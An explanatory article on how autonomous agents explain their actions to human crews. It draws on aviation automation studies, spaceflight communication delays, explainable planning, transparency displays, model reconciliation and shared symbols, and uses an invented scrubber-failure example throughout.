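# How autonomous agents explain themselves to crews: stories, analogies and shared symbols

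## What a crew needs to understand about an autonomous agent

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without step-by-step human commands. It may run the life support of a spacecraft, hold a ship on course, fly an airliner between waypoints or divide a search area among several robots. The people who work with it are its crew. They are still responsible for the outcome, and at any moment one of them, the operator, supervises the agent. The crew needs to know what the agent is doing, why, and what it will do next. An explanation is anything the agent gives them to help them understand this, whether a spoken answer, a line of text or a changed colour on a schedule. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) use the term "explainable agency" for the general ability to explain decisions and the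 reasoning behind them.

### From steering to supervising

Most crews meet an autonomous agent under supervisory control. A person gives a goal or program to a machine with its own sensors, actuators and computer. The machine then acts alone for a limited time and under limited conditions, while the person watches and occasionally takes over or changes the program. In the 1970s, engineers worked on this idea for undersea manipulator arms. With one such system, an operator could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with one button and stop it with another. The routine included a small decision, in which the arm pulled on the nut, measured the force, and kept turning if the nut still held.

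Someone who steers a machine by hand knows what it is doing because she makes every movement herself, but a supervisor has to work it out from displays, the machine's behaviour and her mental model. A mental model is her working picture of what the agent can do, is doing and will do next. Situation awareness is broader, covering the whole situation, including the agent. Mica Endsley, whose account is standard in human-factors research, divides it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

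An invented example, the scrubber case, illustrates these levels. A habitat agent runs two scrubbers, A and B, which remove the carbon dioxide that the crew breathes out. The agent concludes that a valve in A has probably stuck. It takes A offline for six hours, sets B to high and postpones two exercise sessions, because people breathe out more carbon dioxide when they exercise. The crew had expected A to keep running alongside B, but B on high draws 900 W, A draws 400 W, and the habitat has only 1,000 W free. The limit for carbon dioxide is 4.0 mmHg (millimetres of mercury, a unit of pressure), and the agent projects a peak of 3.4 without the exercise sessions and 4.3 with them.

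At the first level, an operator sees that A is off and B is on high. At the second, she also knows that a suspected valve fault took A out of service and that the power supply cannot support A while B is on high. At the third, she knows that the air will stay within the limit as long as nobody exercises. An ordinary status display can provide the first level but does little for the other two. An operator who still expects A to be running may mistake "off" for a new fault and switch A back on, raising the demand on the supply to 1,300 W.

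### When operators lose track of automation

Airline pilots ran into this problem when computers took over much of the work of guiding an aircraft. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on simulator studies, surveys and incident reports, and lists questions pilots asked when describing incidents, including "What is it doing now?" and "Why did it do this?" Woods and Sarter use "automation surprise" to mean that the automation takes an action the crew does not expect, or fails to take one the crew expects.

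The surprise comes late in a sequence that starts when, for example, a pilot makes a wrong entry or the system changes its own settings in response to sensor readings. The crew's picture then differs from the machine's actual state. The crew generally notices this from the aircraft's behaviour rather than the displays, such as when it flies past the point where it should have begun to descend or climbs through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then there may be little time to recover. Woods and Sarter found the risk greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the operator's mental model has gaps, and the system gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

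Mode confusion is a common cause of such surprises. A mode is a setting that determines how a system responds, and mode confusion occurs when an operator believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. On the Boeing 737-300, for example, if a pilot commands too steep a climb in the mode that holds a chosen vertical speed, the flight computer switches by itself to a different mode to keep a safe airspeed.

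Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots understood this machinery. Twenty airline pilots, 14 experienced on the type and six finishing their training for it, each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Just before takeoff, the investigators asked how they would abort the takeoff at 40 knots. The pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle, which sets engine power, because below 64 knots it pushes the throttles forward again if the pilot merely pulls them back. Sixteen of the 20 left that step out. Five could name both relevant display indications during the takeoff run, and one could predict the entire sequence. Later the investigators simulated a failure of the signal that guides the descent to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to realise that its indications had vanished, although they were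 looking straight at the display.

These pilots were volunteers on one aircraft type in the early 1990s, and they described an aborted takeoff rather than performing one, so the figures don't measure how often working crews make errors. But the investigators asked their questions during quiet phases of the flight, when a pilot has time to think. The same pilots coped well with routine work, and fewer than six had any difficulty with tasks such as changing a route or entering a holding pattern. Their competence in normal operation had hidden the gaps in their knowledge, which showed up in the rare situations where a wrong expectation does the most harm.

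Designers often answered such findings by saying that the system had performed as designed. Woods and Sarter treat these incidents as failures of coordination between people and automation, rather than as cases of human error or too much automation. They grant that such accidents are rare, largely because skilled crews work around clumsy systems. Training can build that skill, but airlines told them there was not enough time to teach everything crews had to learn. Cockpit computers of that period also followed fixed rules, which a diligent pilot could in principle study beforehand. An agent that composes a new plan for each situation gives crews less to study in advance, so it has to explain more as it works.

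However, explanations also demand the crew's attention. Woods and Sarter describe an escalation principle: the worse the trouble or the faster the pace, the more monitoring and communication the situation demands. If working with a machine agent takes effort, the operator has to make that effort when they are already busiest. An agent that answered every alarm with a page of reasons would add to the trouble, so choosing what to include in an explanation is a problem in its own right.

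### Distance and small crews

People on the ground do much of the work of understanding the International Space Station's systems. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, counts about 70 flight controllers over three daily shifts, in 22 specialities, with some 660 years of console experience between them. They follow the telemetry, watch what the automated systems do, and guide the crew through procedures. A crewed Mars mission would last about three years. After the first three or four weeks, returning to Earth would take a year, and no supplies could reach the ship in transit. Vera also reports that the station has averaged 1.7 incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis. At that rate, a Mars mission would have about five, though nobody knows how well a figure from a large station in Earth orbit applies to a ship bound for Mars.

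Ground control could not help with such an incident in time. A signal takes 1.2 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?* (2020). In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) examined real incidents from Apollo and the station and asked at what delay each kind of ground support would break down. Wu's *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot* describes the same progression with examples.

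| Round-trip delay | What moves from the ground to the crew | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Very little; the ground commands the vehicle | Space station today |
| About 3 seconds | Piloting | Apollo lunar landing |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Complex tasks without live oversight | Assembly work on a spacewalk |
| 1 to 5 minutes | Time-critical decisions | Restarting a critical system after an unexpected shutdown |
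| About 10 minutes | Managing the state of the whole vehicle | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin |

These thresholds are estimates for delays beyond three seconds, since no crewed mission has yet flown with delays that long. Parisi and colleagues also cite simulated missions on Earth, which showed that a crew and a control centre on a delayed link soon understand a fast-changing emergency differently.

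Their most telling example is a fault that resembles the scrubber case. In 2013 a pump on the station shut itself down, and one of the two cooling loops stopped. Flight controllers began to restart it while colleagues worked out which systems to power down. Half an hour later the loop was still colder than it should have been, and controllers suspected a valve. The investigation ran day and night for 12 days and ended with a spacewalk to replace the pump module. Parisi and colleagues then replayed the first two hours with a communication delay of 20 minutes each way. In that scenario, four astronauts would have to sort through about 30 alarms. One would restart the pump while another checked the procedure, and the other two would decide what to shut down. Nobody would be free to work out why an automated system had acted as it did.

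Wu gives a more recent example from June 2024, when five thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it approached the station. Mission controllers devised a way to recover four of them while an astronaut flew the capsule by hand. With a communication delay of 20 minutes each way, their first suggestion would have arrived at least 40 minutes after the first failure. More training cannot replace prompt help from the ground. Wu puts the present ratio at ten months of training for each month of flight, so a three-year mission would require 30 years of training, but flight operations experts consider two years the most that NASA should plan for.

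NASA's answer is to move some of the expertise on board. Vera wants onboard systems to automate as much as is safe, with the crew as "sensors and hypothesis generators" who can also inhibit the automation. Wu cites a warning from earlier NASA work that automated systems can increase a crew's workload in abnormal situations if their designers neglect the human side. According to Military Aerospace's *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*, the agency has asked companies, for planning purposes only, about tools that combine physics-based reasoning, stored knowledge and machine learning. The mixture matters to a crew because these techniques differ greatly in what they can report about themselves.

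### What different agents can report

A planner works from an explicit model that lists the possible actions, the conditions each requires, the effects each has, and the goals and limits to respect. It searches for a sequence of actions that meets the goals. Because the search uses named items such as "scrubber A" or "power available", the program can keep a record that people can read. In the scrubber case, the record might show that the planner rejected running A beside B on high (1,300 W needed, 1,000 W free), rejected keeping the exercise sessions (a peak of 4.3 against a limit of 4.0), and chose the plan that peaks at 3.4.

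Langley and colleagues say such an agent should be able to use its record to list the alternatives it considered, give the reasons for its choice, report its actions in more or less detail, and explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It should do this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar. It therefore needs to store the options and their values in memory during the search, because a planner that saves only the finished plan cannot later report the options it rejected. Theirs is a short position paper. They built no system, and in 2017 they knew of none that met all their requirements. They also had in mind an agent that reports after its mission, whereas the crew in the habitat needs to know while A is still off.

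A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to turn sensor readings directly into actions. It can report the readings it received, the action it chose and often a numerical score for each option. It has no readable model behind the choice, so no part of it necessarily corresponds to the statement "the valve in A has stuck". If the crew sees that sentence on a screen, a second program has probably produced it by interpreting the policy. Langley and colleagues single out common machine-learning methods because what they learn is opaque.

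A language-model agent, the third kind, acts by generating text. Given instructions, sensor readings and a log, the model writes a command such as "set B to high", and it can write a justification in the same way. Its account will usually be the most fluent of the three and the easiest to question further, but nothing guarantees that the justification matches whatever led to the command. The justification can have influenced the action only if the model wrote it first. Many practical systems are hybrids in which, for example, a language model puts a planner's record into words. Such an account deserves more trust than one written from the outcome alone, because someone can check it against the record.

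### Forms of explanation, and whether they are faithful

An agent's designers must choose a form for its explanations, such as a story, an analogy or a shared symbol. A story orders events by time, cause and motive, as in "A valve in A has probably stuck, so I shut A down, set B to high to compensate, and moved two exercise sessions to keep the air within its limit." An analogy applies the relations in a familiar case, the source, to an unfamiliar one, the target, as in "With one lane of the bridge closed for repair, the other carries all the traffic, and some of it has to wait." A shared symbol is a human-made word, icon, colour or plan term that the agent and crew both use for the same thing. For example, "offline" is a shared symbol if both use it to mean that A is shut down and will not start until somebody clears it.

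Any of these can be clear and still give the wrong reason. A faithful explanation reports what produced the agent's action, while a plausible one only has to fit what the listener already knows. Suppose an astronaut asks why scrubber A is offline, and the agent answers that the habitat cannot power both scrubbers. The numbers behind that answer are correct, but the power limit explains only why A cannot run beside B on high. The agent took A offline because its valve was stuck. An astronaut who believes the answer might switch off 300 W of other equipment and restart A with the valve still stuck. She cannot tell from the wording that the answer is wrong, so someone has to check it against what the agent did.

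A faithful explanation can also be wrong about the world. If the agent diagnoses a faulty valve when a sensor has actually failed, the explanation passes that mistake on to the crew. But it also identifies the valve, so an astronaut can inspect it.

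## Deciding what to explain, and when

A planner may examine thousands of options before choosing one, but an operator dealing with an alarm may have time to read only one sentence. To choose that sentence, the agent can work out what the operator is asking, find where her model of the agent differs from the agent's own, and send the smallest correction that answers her question. It also has to decide whether to send the correction now, later or only if she asks.

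### What the operator wants to know

Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, treat a request for an explanation as an attempt to get hold of something that the questioner does not know and believes the system does. An answer such as "it brought me closer to the goal" fails because she knew that already. They list six questions that people put to a planner:

- Why did you do that?
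- Why didn't you do what I would have done?
- Why is your plan cheaper, safer or more efficient than mine?
- Why can't you do that?
- Why do you need a new plan now?
- Why don't you need a new plan now?

"Why did you do that?" can mean different things depending on the length of the plan. In a long plan, it may mean that the operator cannot see which later step the action serves. Fox and colleagues give the example of a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to prepare for the evening peak, when the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure. An operator who asks about the reversal that afternoon needs to be told about the evening peak. In a short plan, an operator can usually see such links herself, so the question more often means "I would have done something else." It is then a contrastive question, "why this plan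 and not that one?", but she leaves the second plan unstated.

To answer a contrastive question, the planner can simulate its plan up to the point where the operator would have acted differently, insert her action and plan again from there. The new plan may undo her action, or it may rejoin the original plan a few steps later, in which case the agent can compare the total time or resources each route takes. The planner may also find no valid plan. Suppose the operator in the scrubber case asks why the agent did not keep the exercise sessions. The planner puts them back and finds no way to keep the carbon dioxide within its limit.

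Such comparisons depend on what counts as better. A crew doctor who wants to protect exercise time and an engineer who wants to spare scrubber B may rank the same two plans differently. Fox and colleagues suggest that the agent point out when the operator's measure differs from the planner's, and they propose scoring both plans on both measures. Their paper gives early results and two worked examples, but no test with operators.

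Contrastive questions are also harder for the agent to answer than the others. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, note that a robot can use its plan and its knowledge of the present to explain what it is doing and why. To explain why it did one thing instead of another, it has to work out what would have happened if it had acted differently. A planner can do this by rerunning its model, but a learned policy on its own has no such model, so a designer has to supply one.

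### Three levels of transparency

Designers often have to decide what a display should show when nobody has asked a question. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposes a model for this, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory. It defines transparency as how well an interface helps an operator understand an agent's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. The model's three levels come from Endsley's account of situation awareness.

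| Level | What the display shows | In the scrubber case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goals, current state and proposed actions | A off for six hours, B on high, two exercise sessions postponed |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | Valve in A probably stuck; 1,000 W free; carbon dioxide limit of 4.0 mmHg |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain that is | Peak of 3.4 mmHg, provided nobody exercises and B keeps working |

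Each of Endsley's levels of understanding builds on the one below. The levels in the transparency model describe information on a display, and an operator does not always need all three. Chen and colleagues suggest that under time pressure the proposed action and its projected outcome may be enough. For the scrubbers, that might be "A off, B on high; air stays within its limit if nobody exercises." This message leaves out the reason, which is safe only if the operator is not about to switch A back on. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019) also point out, in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, that the right display depends on how much detail the task requires and how long the operator has to respond.

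According to Chen and colleagues, transparency should lower trust in an agent when it reveals that the agent is unreliable. They want operators to accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong (failing to override it is called overreliance). They also expect workload to rise with each level because operators have more to read, though the agent can offset some of this by calculating things for them, such as the projected peak.

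Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested the model on 45 college students, assigning 15 to each of three displays. The students watched a simulated ground robot travel with a squad of soldiers through six scenarios, and answered the same eight questions three times in each. The simplest display had icons that turned from green to yellow or red as the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition or communications got worse. The second added coloured zones to the map, marking where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground might affect the robot and where conditions favoured it. The third also showed how certain each zone was and what condition the robot would be in at the end of the route.

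| Measure | Status only | Status and zones | Status, zones and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on why the robot's resources had dropped | 31% | 86% | 79% |
| Correct on four questions that every display could answer | 78% | 78% | 76% |
| Workload rating | 38 | 37 | 41 |
| Change in trust score over the session | −1.9 | +3.5 | −1.4 |

The large gap in the first row is partly a result of the study's design. Students with the simplest display saw no zones, so they could only guess why the robot had lost battery power or communications. Boyce and colleagues judged this unfair and left three such questions out of the comparison across all groups. On the four questions they kept, the displays differed in a combined test (p = 0.014) but not in follow-up tests on individual questions, and the fullest display had the lowest average. In their summary, they report no significant difference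 in awareness, but in the body of the report they claim partial support for the prediction that awareness rises with each level. The averages fit the summary better. The trust result only just reached significance (p = 0.045), and a second trust questionnaire did not reproduce it. Workload did not differ significantly.

The study was also a weak test of the third level, because none of the eight questions asked directly what would happen next. The students did not accept or reject any advice either, so we cannot tell whether the robot deserved a higher trust score. People who could see the hazards could usually say why the robot was in trouble, even though no text on the display gave the reason. This is some support for displaying constraints, but the argument for adding projections was still mostly theoretical.

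### Finding the smallest correction

The transparency model sorts information by type and doesn't account for what a particular operator already knows. Model reconciliation starts from that knowledge, and its explanations bring the operator's model of the agent closer to the agent's own. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) develops this approach at book length and compares the agent to a physician, who explains a diagnosis one way to a patient and another way to a colleague.

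Let M^R be the agent's model, which contains its goals, the facts it relies on, and the conditions, effects and costs of its actions. Let M^R_h be the human's model of the agent, meaning what she believes M^R contains. Write C(π, M) for the cost of plan π under model M, and C*(M) for the lowest cost of any plan that works under M. The agent chose π because it is optimal under its own model:

C(π, M^R) = C*(M^R)

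The operator is puzzled because, under her model, π either fails or costs more than some other plan. An explanation is a set of changes E, each of which corrects one item in her model to match M^R, such that π becomes optimal for her too:

C(π, M^R_h + E) = C*(M^R_h + E)

The best explanation is the smallest set of differences between the models that makes π optimal. A program can find it by trying each difference alone, then each pair, and so on, running the planner each time to check. Ten differences give 1,024 possible sets, so a practical system may have to settle for an approximate answer.

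In the scrubber case, suppose the operator knows that A's valve is stuck but A can still do some work, and that B alone can keep the air within its limit only if both exercise sessions are postponed. The only thing she doesn't know is that the habitat has just 1,000 W free. The best plan is the one that postpones the fewest sessions. In her model, that plan runs A alongside B on high and postpones none, whereas the agent's plan postpones two. Adding the power limit to her model rules out her plan, which needs 900 + 400 = 1,300 W, and makes the agent's plan the best one left. The agent therefore only needs to tell her, "B on high leaves 100 W, and A needs 400."

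A second operator was asleep when the valve stuck and thinks scrubber A is healthy. The power limit alone will not explain the agent's decision to her, because she believes the agent could have left both scrubbers on their normal settings and postponed nothing, so the agent must also tell her about the valve. The calculation therefore rules out an answer that mentions only power, which would be true but might mislead an astronaut into restarting a faulty scrubber.

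All this assumes that the agent knows what each operator believes. In practice it has to infer this from her training, the questions she asks and the alerts she has acknowledged, though she may acknowledge an alert without understanding it. Sreedharan and colleagues devote a chapter to acquiring models of what a person believes, including uncertain ones. The agent can keep a set of models that the operator might hold and send the smallest explanation that works for all of them. If it cannot tell which of the two operators is on duty, it mentions both the valve and the power limit. The message gets longer as the uncertainty grows. The agent can shorten it by first asking, "Did you see the valve warning?", although the question also takes up her attention. A designer can also give the agent a standard starting model for each crew role, which the agent corrects as it learns about the person.

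The smallest explanation can also stop being enough when the operator learns something new. Suppose the first operator later reads that A has a low setting that draws only 100 W. She now has a plan that fits the supply, so the agent's choice looks wrong again until she learns that the low setting does not work with a stuck valve. The method assumes that she will draw the right conclusion from a new fact, as a planner would, but a tired person may not do the sum. It also requires that she and the agent use the same words for the same things. Every change in E has to come from M^R, because the search could otherwise return a falsehood that satisfied her just as well.

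### Which parts of a plan to report

Sometimes the operator only wants to know what the agent is going to do. Reading out the plan from the first step to the last is the obvious answer, but early steps often say little about where the plan is heading. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, choose the steps that would most reduce the listener's uncertainty. Their robot estimates how likely the listener thinks each possible plan is. In simplified form, if P_h(π) is the probability she gives to the robot's real plan, the information gained from a message o is

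log P_h(π | o) − log P_h(π)

Suppose a crew member thinks the habitat agent has three equally likely plans. All three set B to high, two of them, including the real one, take A offline, and only the real one postpones exercise. Hearing "B is on high" leaves the probability of the real plan at one in three, a gain of zero. "A is offline" raises it to one in two, a gain of 0.58 bits. "Two exercise sessions are postponed" makes her certain, a gain of 1.58 bits, so the agent should report that first. The formula also penalises false reports, because reporting a step that is not in the plan would reduce the probability of the real plan to zero, a gain of minus infinity.

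Persiani and Hellström tested this on ten people, who each worked through 12 scenarios with a simulated warehouse robot. The robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors. Participants saw its plan one sentence at a time, and after each sentence they picked its goal from three options or said they did not know. The plans averaged about nine steps. When the robot gave the most informative steps first, participants picked the right goal 85% of the time after two sentences. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot listed its steps backwards, and nearly all of it when the robot started from the beginning. In one scenario, the most informative step was "I will grab a red circle", while the plan itself began with a drive to the central corridor.

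The study had only ten participants, and the method assumes that the listener already knows what the robot can do. It also identifies the plan without justifying it. A crew member who hears about the postponed sessions knows which plan the agent has chosen, but she may well ask why, and then she needs a correction to her model. Arranging the selected events into an account is a separate problem.

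### Before, during or after the task

Explanations can directly affect decisions when people have time to review them, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). But crews often hand work to an agent because they are too busy to do it themselves, so they are also too busy to read an explanation of it. One proposal is to move much of the explanation to a briefing before the task or a debriefing after it.

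In the habitat, a briefing could tell the crew that if either scrubber fails, the agent will run the other on high and postpone exercise, because there isn't enough power for both. During the failure, the agent needs to send only "Scrubber A failed, backup plan running, no exercise for six hours." At the debriefing, it can go through the sensor readings, the options it rejected and anything that departed from the briefing. This works best for foreseen failures. An agent that makes a new plan during a failure will sometimes do something that no briefing covered, and an agent that keeps learning may no longer behave as the briefing described. A debriefing can prepare the crew for next time, but it comes too late to help them with the current decision.

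The agent can explain whatever the crew still needs to know during the task either on request or unprompted. Waiting for requests avoids interrupting a busy operator, but she can ask only about things she has noticed. The airline pilots who missed the vanished indications on their display would not have known to ask. Unprompted messages can alert operators to what they have missed, but they also interrupt them. Fox and colleagues describe software that keeps a list of the facts a plan depends on and notifies the planner when one of them changes. The agent could use the same list to decide when to interrupt. A drop in the power supply that the plan relies on would justify a message, whereas a change in something the plan doesn't depend on could wait until somebody asked.

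Leaving the choice to operators may not solve the problem. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but that letting them choose the level of transparency was no better than a fixed setting.

### A chat interface for underwater vehicles

MIRIAM, a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles, answers operators' typed questions about a vehicle's position, battery or progress. It also sends unprompted messages about faults, low batteries and completed objectives, and keeps critical alerts pinned on the screen. Heriot-Watt University developed it with SeeByte, a company whose software plans and runs missions for these vehicles.

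Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Keep Me in the Loop*, tested it with 16 people who had helped develop SeeByte's existing map display. The participants watched a simulated mission at eight times normal speed, with the chat beside the map. The experimenter paused the mission eight times to ask a question, such as whether the battery would last until the vehicle reached its recovery point. On average, participants answered 85% of the questions correctly, using the chat for 6.3 of the eight answers and the map for 3.9, sometimes both. Those who used the chat more answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 after allowing for differences in how strongly people prefer spatial images. Those who used the map more answered fewer correctly, with a correlation of −0.58.

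Robb and colleagues conclude that adding chat supports situation awareness. Even people who had built the map preferred the chat. But the study had no group that worked without it, so the correlations cannot show that the chat caused the better answers. People who follow a mission closely may also be quicker to use a new tool. And because participants looked up answers in the interface when asked, a high score may reflect fast look-up as much as a good understanding of the mission.

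The participants rated the combined interface at about 76 out of 100 for usability and the chat 3 out of 5 for satisfaction. MIRIAM answered 79% of their queries appropriately, or 86% excluding those that were misspelled or outside its scope. Five people praised its notifications. Two thought there was sometimes too much information, though one of them suspected this was because the mission had been sped up. Another complained that MIRIAM could report a general electric fault but could not explain what that was.

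The version they tested mostly reported status. In *Explain Yourself*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) added answers to "why" and "why not" questions. They had an expert watch mission videos and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing, then turned the explanations into a decision tree. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission so far and lists the possible reasons, labelling each as high, medium or low confidence. When asked why a vehicle was spiralling upwards, it gave two reasons with medium confidence: the vehicle was getting a GPS fix, or it was moving to a safe depth. When asked again later, it gave only the GPS fix, with high confidence.

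Listing every possible reason makes an answer more complete, while listing only the near-certain ones makes it more reliable. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues left the best balance to future tests. Informal feedback also suggested that words such as "probably" might lower operators' confidence in the whole system, so they thought such wording could be unsuitable for high-risk work. Yet an operator who does not know that a reason is uncertain may act on it too readily. Their approach works with any kind of autonomy software because the reasons come from the expert, but this also means that an answer can be plausible without reflecting how the software actually made its decision.

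Researchers have also proposed a two-way communications manager, software that would decide which messages between the agent and crew to send at once, which to hold for a quieter moment, and which to keep until somebody asks. It would have to estimate what each person knows and how busy they are, but agents are still poor at anticipating what people need. Robb and colleagues similarly aim for a shared chat for people and robots, which software would filter into a digest of the important messages.

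The manager would also pass information from the crew to the agent. If the operator in the habitat knows that she can safely switch off 300 W of laboratory equipment, the agent's model needs correcting. With 1,300 W free, the agent can reconsider running A at the same time as B and work out whether the exercise sessions can go ahead after all.

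## Choosing symbols that crew and agent read the same way

An agent can report the right fact and still mislead the crew if they understand a word in the report differently. "Scrubber A offline" might mean that A has stopped, or only that the agent has sent the command to stop it. A usually stops when commanded, so the misunderstanding may go unnoticed until a command fails.

A planner's model already contains such words, but somebody has to supply them for a learned policy. Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues (2021), in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, argue that an agent should be able to use human symbols with its crew, whatever representations it uses internally. They leave open whether machines need symbols to reason well. They favor symbols because the alternatives are worse for people. The crew could learn to read the agent's internal representations, but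 then people would be adapting to the machine. Or crew and agent could exchange video, recorded movements and highlighted images. That may work for a skill that is hard to put into words, but an astronaut would have to watch a lot of video to discover that the power supply cannot support two scrubbers. Kambhampati and colleagues suspect that people developed language to avoid this kind of effort.

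They would keep pictures and demonstrations alongside the words. But they don't think symbols an agent invents for its own efficiency will work, because nothing ensures that they match human ones. They also want people to use symbols to advise the agent. In one system from their group, a person training an agent names the objects that matter in a scene, and an object detector finds them in the image, so the trainer doesn't have to mark them by hand.

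Their proposal requires designers to collect a vocabulary, ground each word, and extend the vocabulary when a word is missing. The vocabulary can come from the crew, the engineers or the manuals. Grounding a word means tying it to states of the world or of the agent with a rule or classifier. This should follow the crew's understanding of the word, so for specialised terms the designers need examples from the people who will use them. Extending the vocabulary is difficult because an agent can often find some explanation in the words it already has, and that explanation may be wrong. Model reconciliation, which corrects an operator's model of the agent, depends on all three tasks, since a correction is useless if she understands its words differently. The proposal appears in a position paper, which draws its evidence from the group's own prototypes.

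### What a symbol is tied to

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, operators misread a lamp because they were wrong about what it measured. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened. Seconds later, when the pressure had fallen far enough for the valve to close, the control system cut the power that held it open, and the lamp went out. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the lamp showed only whether the valve was receiving power to open. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant through it.

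The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which reported later that year. The operators' procedure treated a temperature above 200°F in the pipe beyond the valve as a sign that it was open, and the recorded temperature reached 285°F. But they were used to high readings there, which they put down to a small leak. They also took a high water level in one tank, the pressuriser, to mean that the whole system was full, and cut back the emergency cooling water. The lamp was one cause among several, and it mattered because it seemed to show the valve's position directly.

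An agent's display can have the same flaw. If "A offline" appears as soon as the agent sends the shutdown command, it tells the crew only what the agent intended. Basing the label on the current A's fan draws would show whether A has actually stopped. The crew may want to see both, as "shutdown commanded" and "shutdown confirmed", because a gap between them is a sign of a fault.

A symbol can also mislead when it has two groundings, each correct in its own setting. On the Airbus A320 of the early 1990s, pilots set the descent with a single knob and a display window that had two modes. The window showed −3.3 for a path sloping down at 3.3 degrees in one mode, and −33 for a descent of 3,300 feet per minute in the other, because it left off the last two zeros. On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148 began its descent towards Strasbourg at about 3,300 feet per minute and hit a mountainside,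 killing 87 of the 96 people on board. At 150 knots, a slope of 3.3 degrees would have meant about 880 feet per minute.

The French commission of inquiry could not establish why the aircraft descended so fast. It thought the pilots had probably confused the two modes or entered the wrong value, and it considered an equipment fault unlikely but did not rule it out. The cockpit displayed the active mode, but pilots busy with the approach had to check it to know what the digits meant. Airbus later changed the window to show descent rates with four digits. An agent's designers can easily avoid the problem by always printing the unit, since a bare "4.3" on the habitat's screen could be a carbon dioxide level or the number of hours until A comes back.

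Some symbols are uncertain even when everybody agrees on what they mean. Suppose nothing in scrubber A measures directly whether a valve has stuck. The agent then needs a classifier, a program that sorts sensor readings into "valve stuck" and "valve not stuck". Kambhampati and colleagues describe learned groundings as "noisy at best", and a short calculation shows how much the noise matters. Say that A's output drops, and that stuck valves cause 10% of such drops. The classifier detects 90% of stuck valves and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases. When the label "valve stuck" appears, the probability that it is right is

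(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 67%

Out of 1,000 drops in output, 100 come from stuck valves, and the classifier labels 90 of those "valve stuck". It also gives that label to 45 of the other 900. It is right in 94.5% of all cases, but one in three of its "valve stuck" labels is false.

The probability that the label is right depends heavily on how common the fault is. If stuck valves caused 1% of the drops, the label would be right only 15% of the time, and if they caused half, it would be right 95% of the time. On a new spacecraft, nobody has seen enough failures to know this rate well. If an astronaut runs an independent test with the same error rates and it also indicates a stuck valve, the probability rises from 67% to 97%. A second classifier that reads the same airflow sensor would add much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. Until an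 independent test is done, the message should include the doubt, as in "Valve in A probably stuck, two chances in three", so that the crew inspects the valve before starting a repair that may be unnecessary, as they might if the message said only "valve stuck".

### Explaining an agent that has no words of its own

*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agent that plans with a neural network or an unreadable simulator can still answer in the crew's vocabulary. The method requires only that a program can try out actions in the agent's model and check the results. When a user asks a contrastive question by proposing a different plan, the agent explains that this plan would either fail or do worse than the agent's own on the measure it optimizes.

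Users list the concepts they think matter. For each one, a classifier learns from examples to recognise whether the concept is present. If the user's plan fails in the agent's model, the program finds the first action that fails and looks for a missing precondition, a condition that must hold for the action to work. Every concept that is absent at that moment is a candidate. The program tries the same action in many similar situations. If the action works while a candidate is absent, that candidate cannot be a precondition, so the program drops it.

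Suppose an operator in the habitat asks why the agent doesn't start A while B is on high. In the agent's simulator, doing so overloads the supply. Three concepts on the crew's list are absent at that moment: "400 W spare", "crew asleep" and "hatch open". The program tries starting A in other simulated situations. It works in one where the crew is awake and the hatch is closed, so the program drops "crew asleep" and "hatch open". It never works without 400 W to spare, so the agent answers that starting A requires "400 W spare". If the crew's list had included nothing about power, the program would have dropped every candidate and reported that the vocabulary is incomplete.

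For a plan that works but costs too much, the program looks for a lower limit on the cost of each action. If c₁ to cₖ are concepts and a is an action, then

C_abs({c₁, …, cₖ}, a) = the lowest cost of a in any situation where c₁ to cₖ all hold

The agent can then report the minimum cost of an action under those conditions. Sreedharan and colleagues illustrate this with a modified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent's plan, which jumps over a skull, costs 20 in total, while attacking with the skull on the left costs at least 500. The program searches for a small set of concepts that is enough to show that the user's plan costs more than the agent's.

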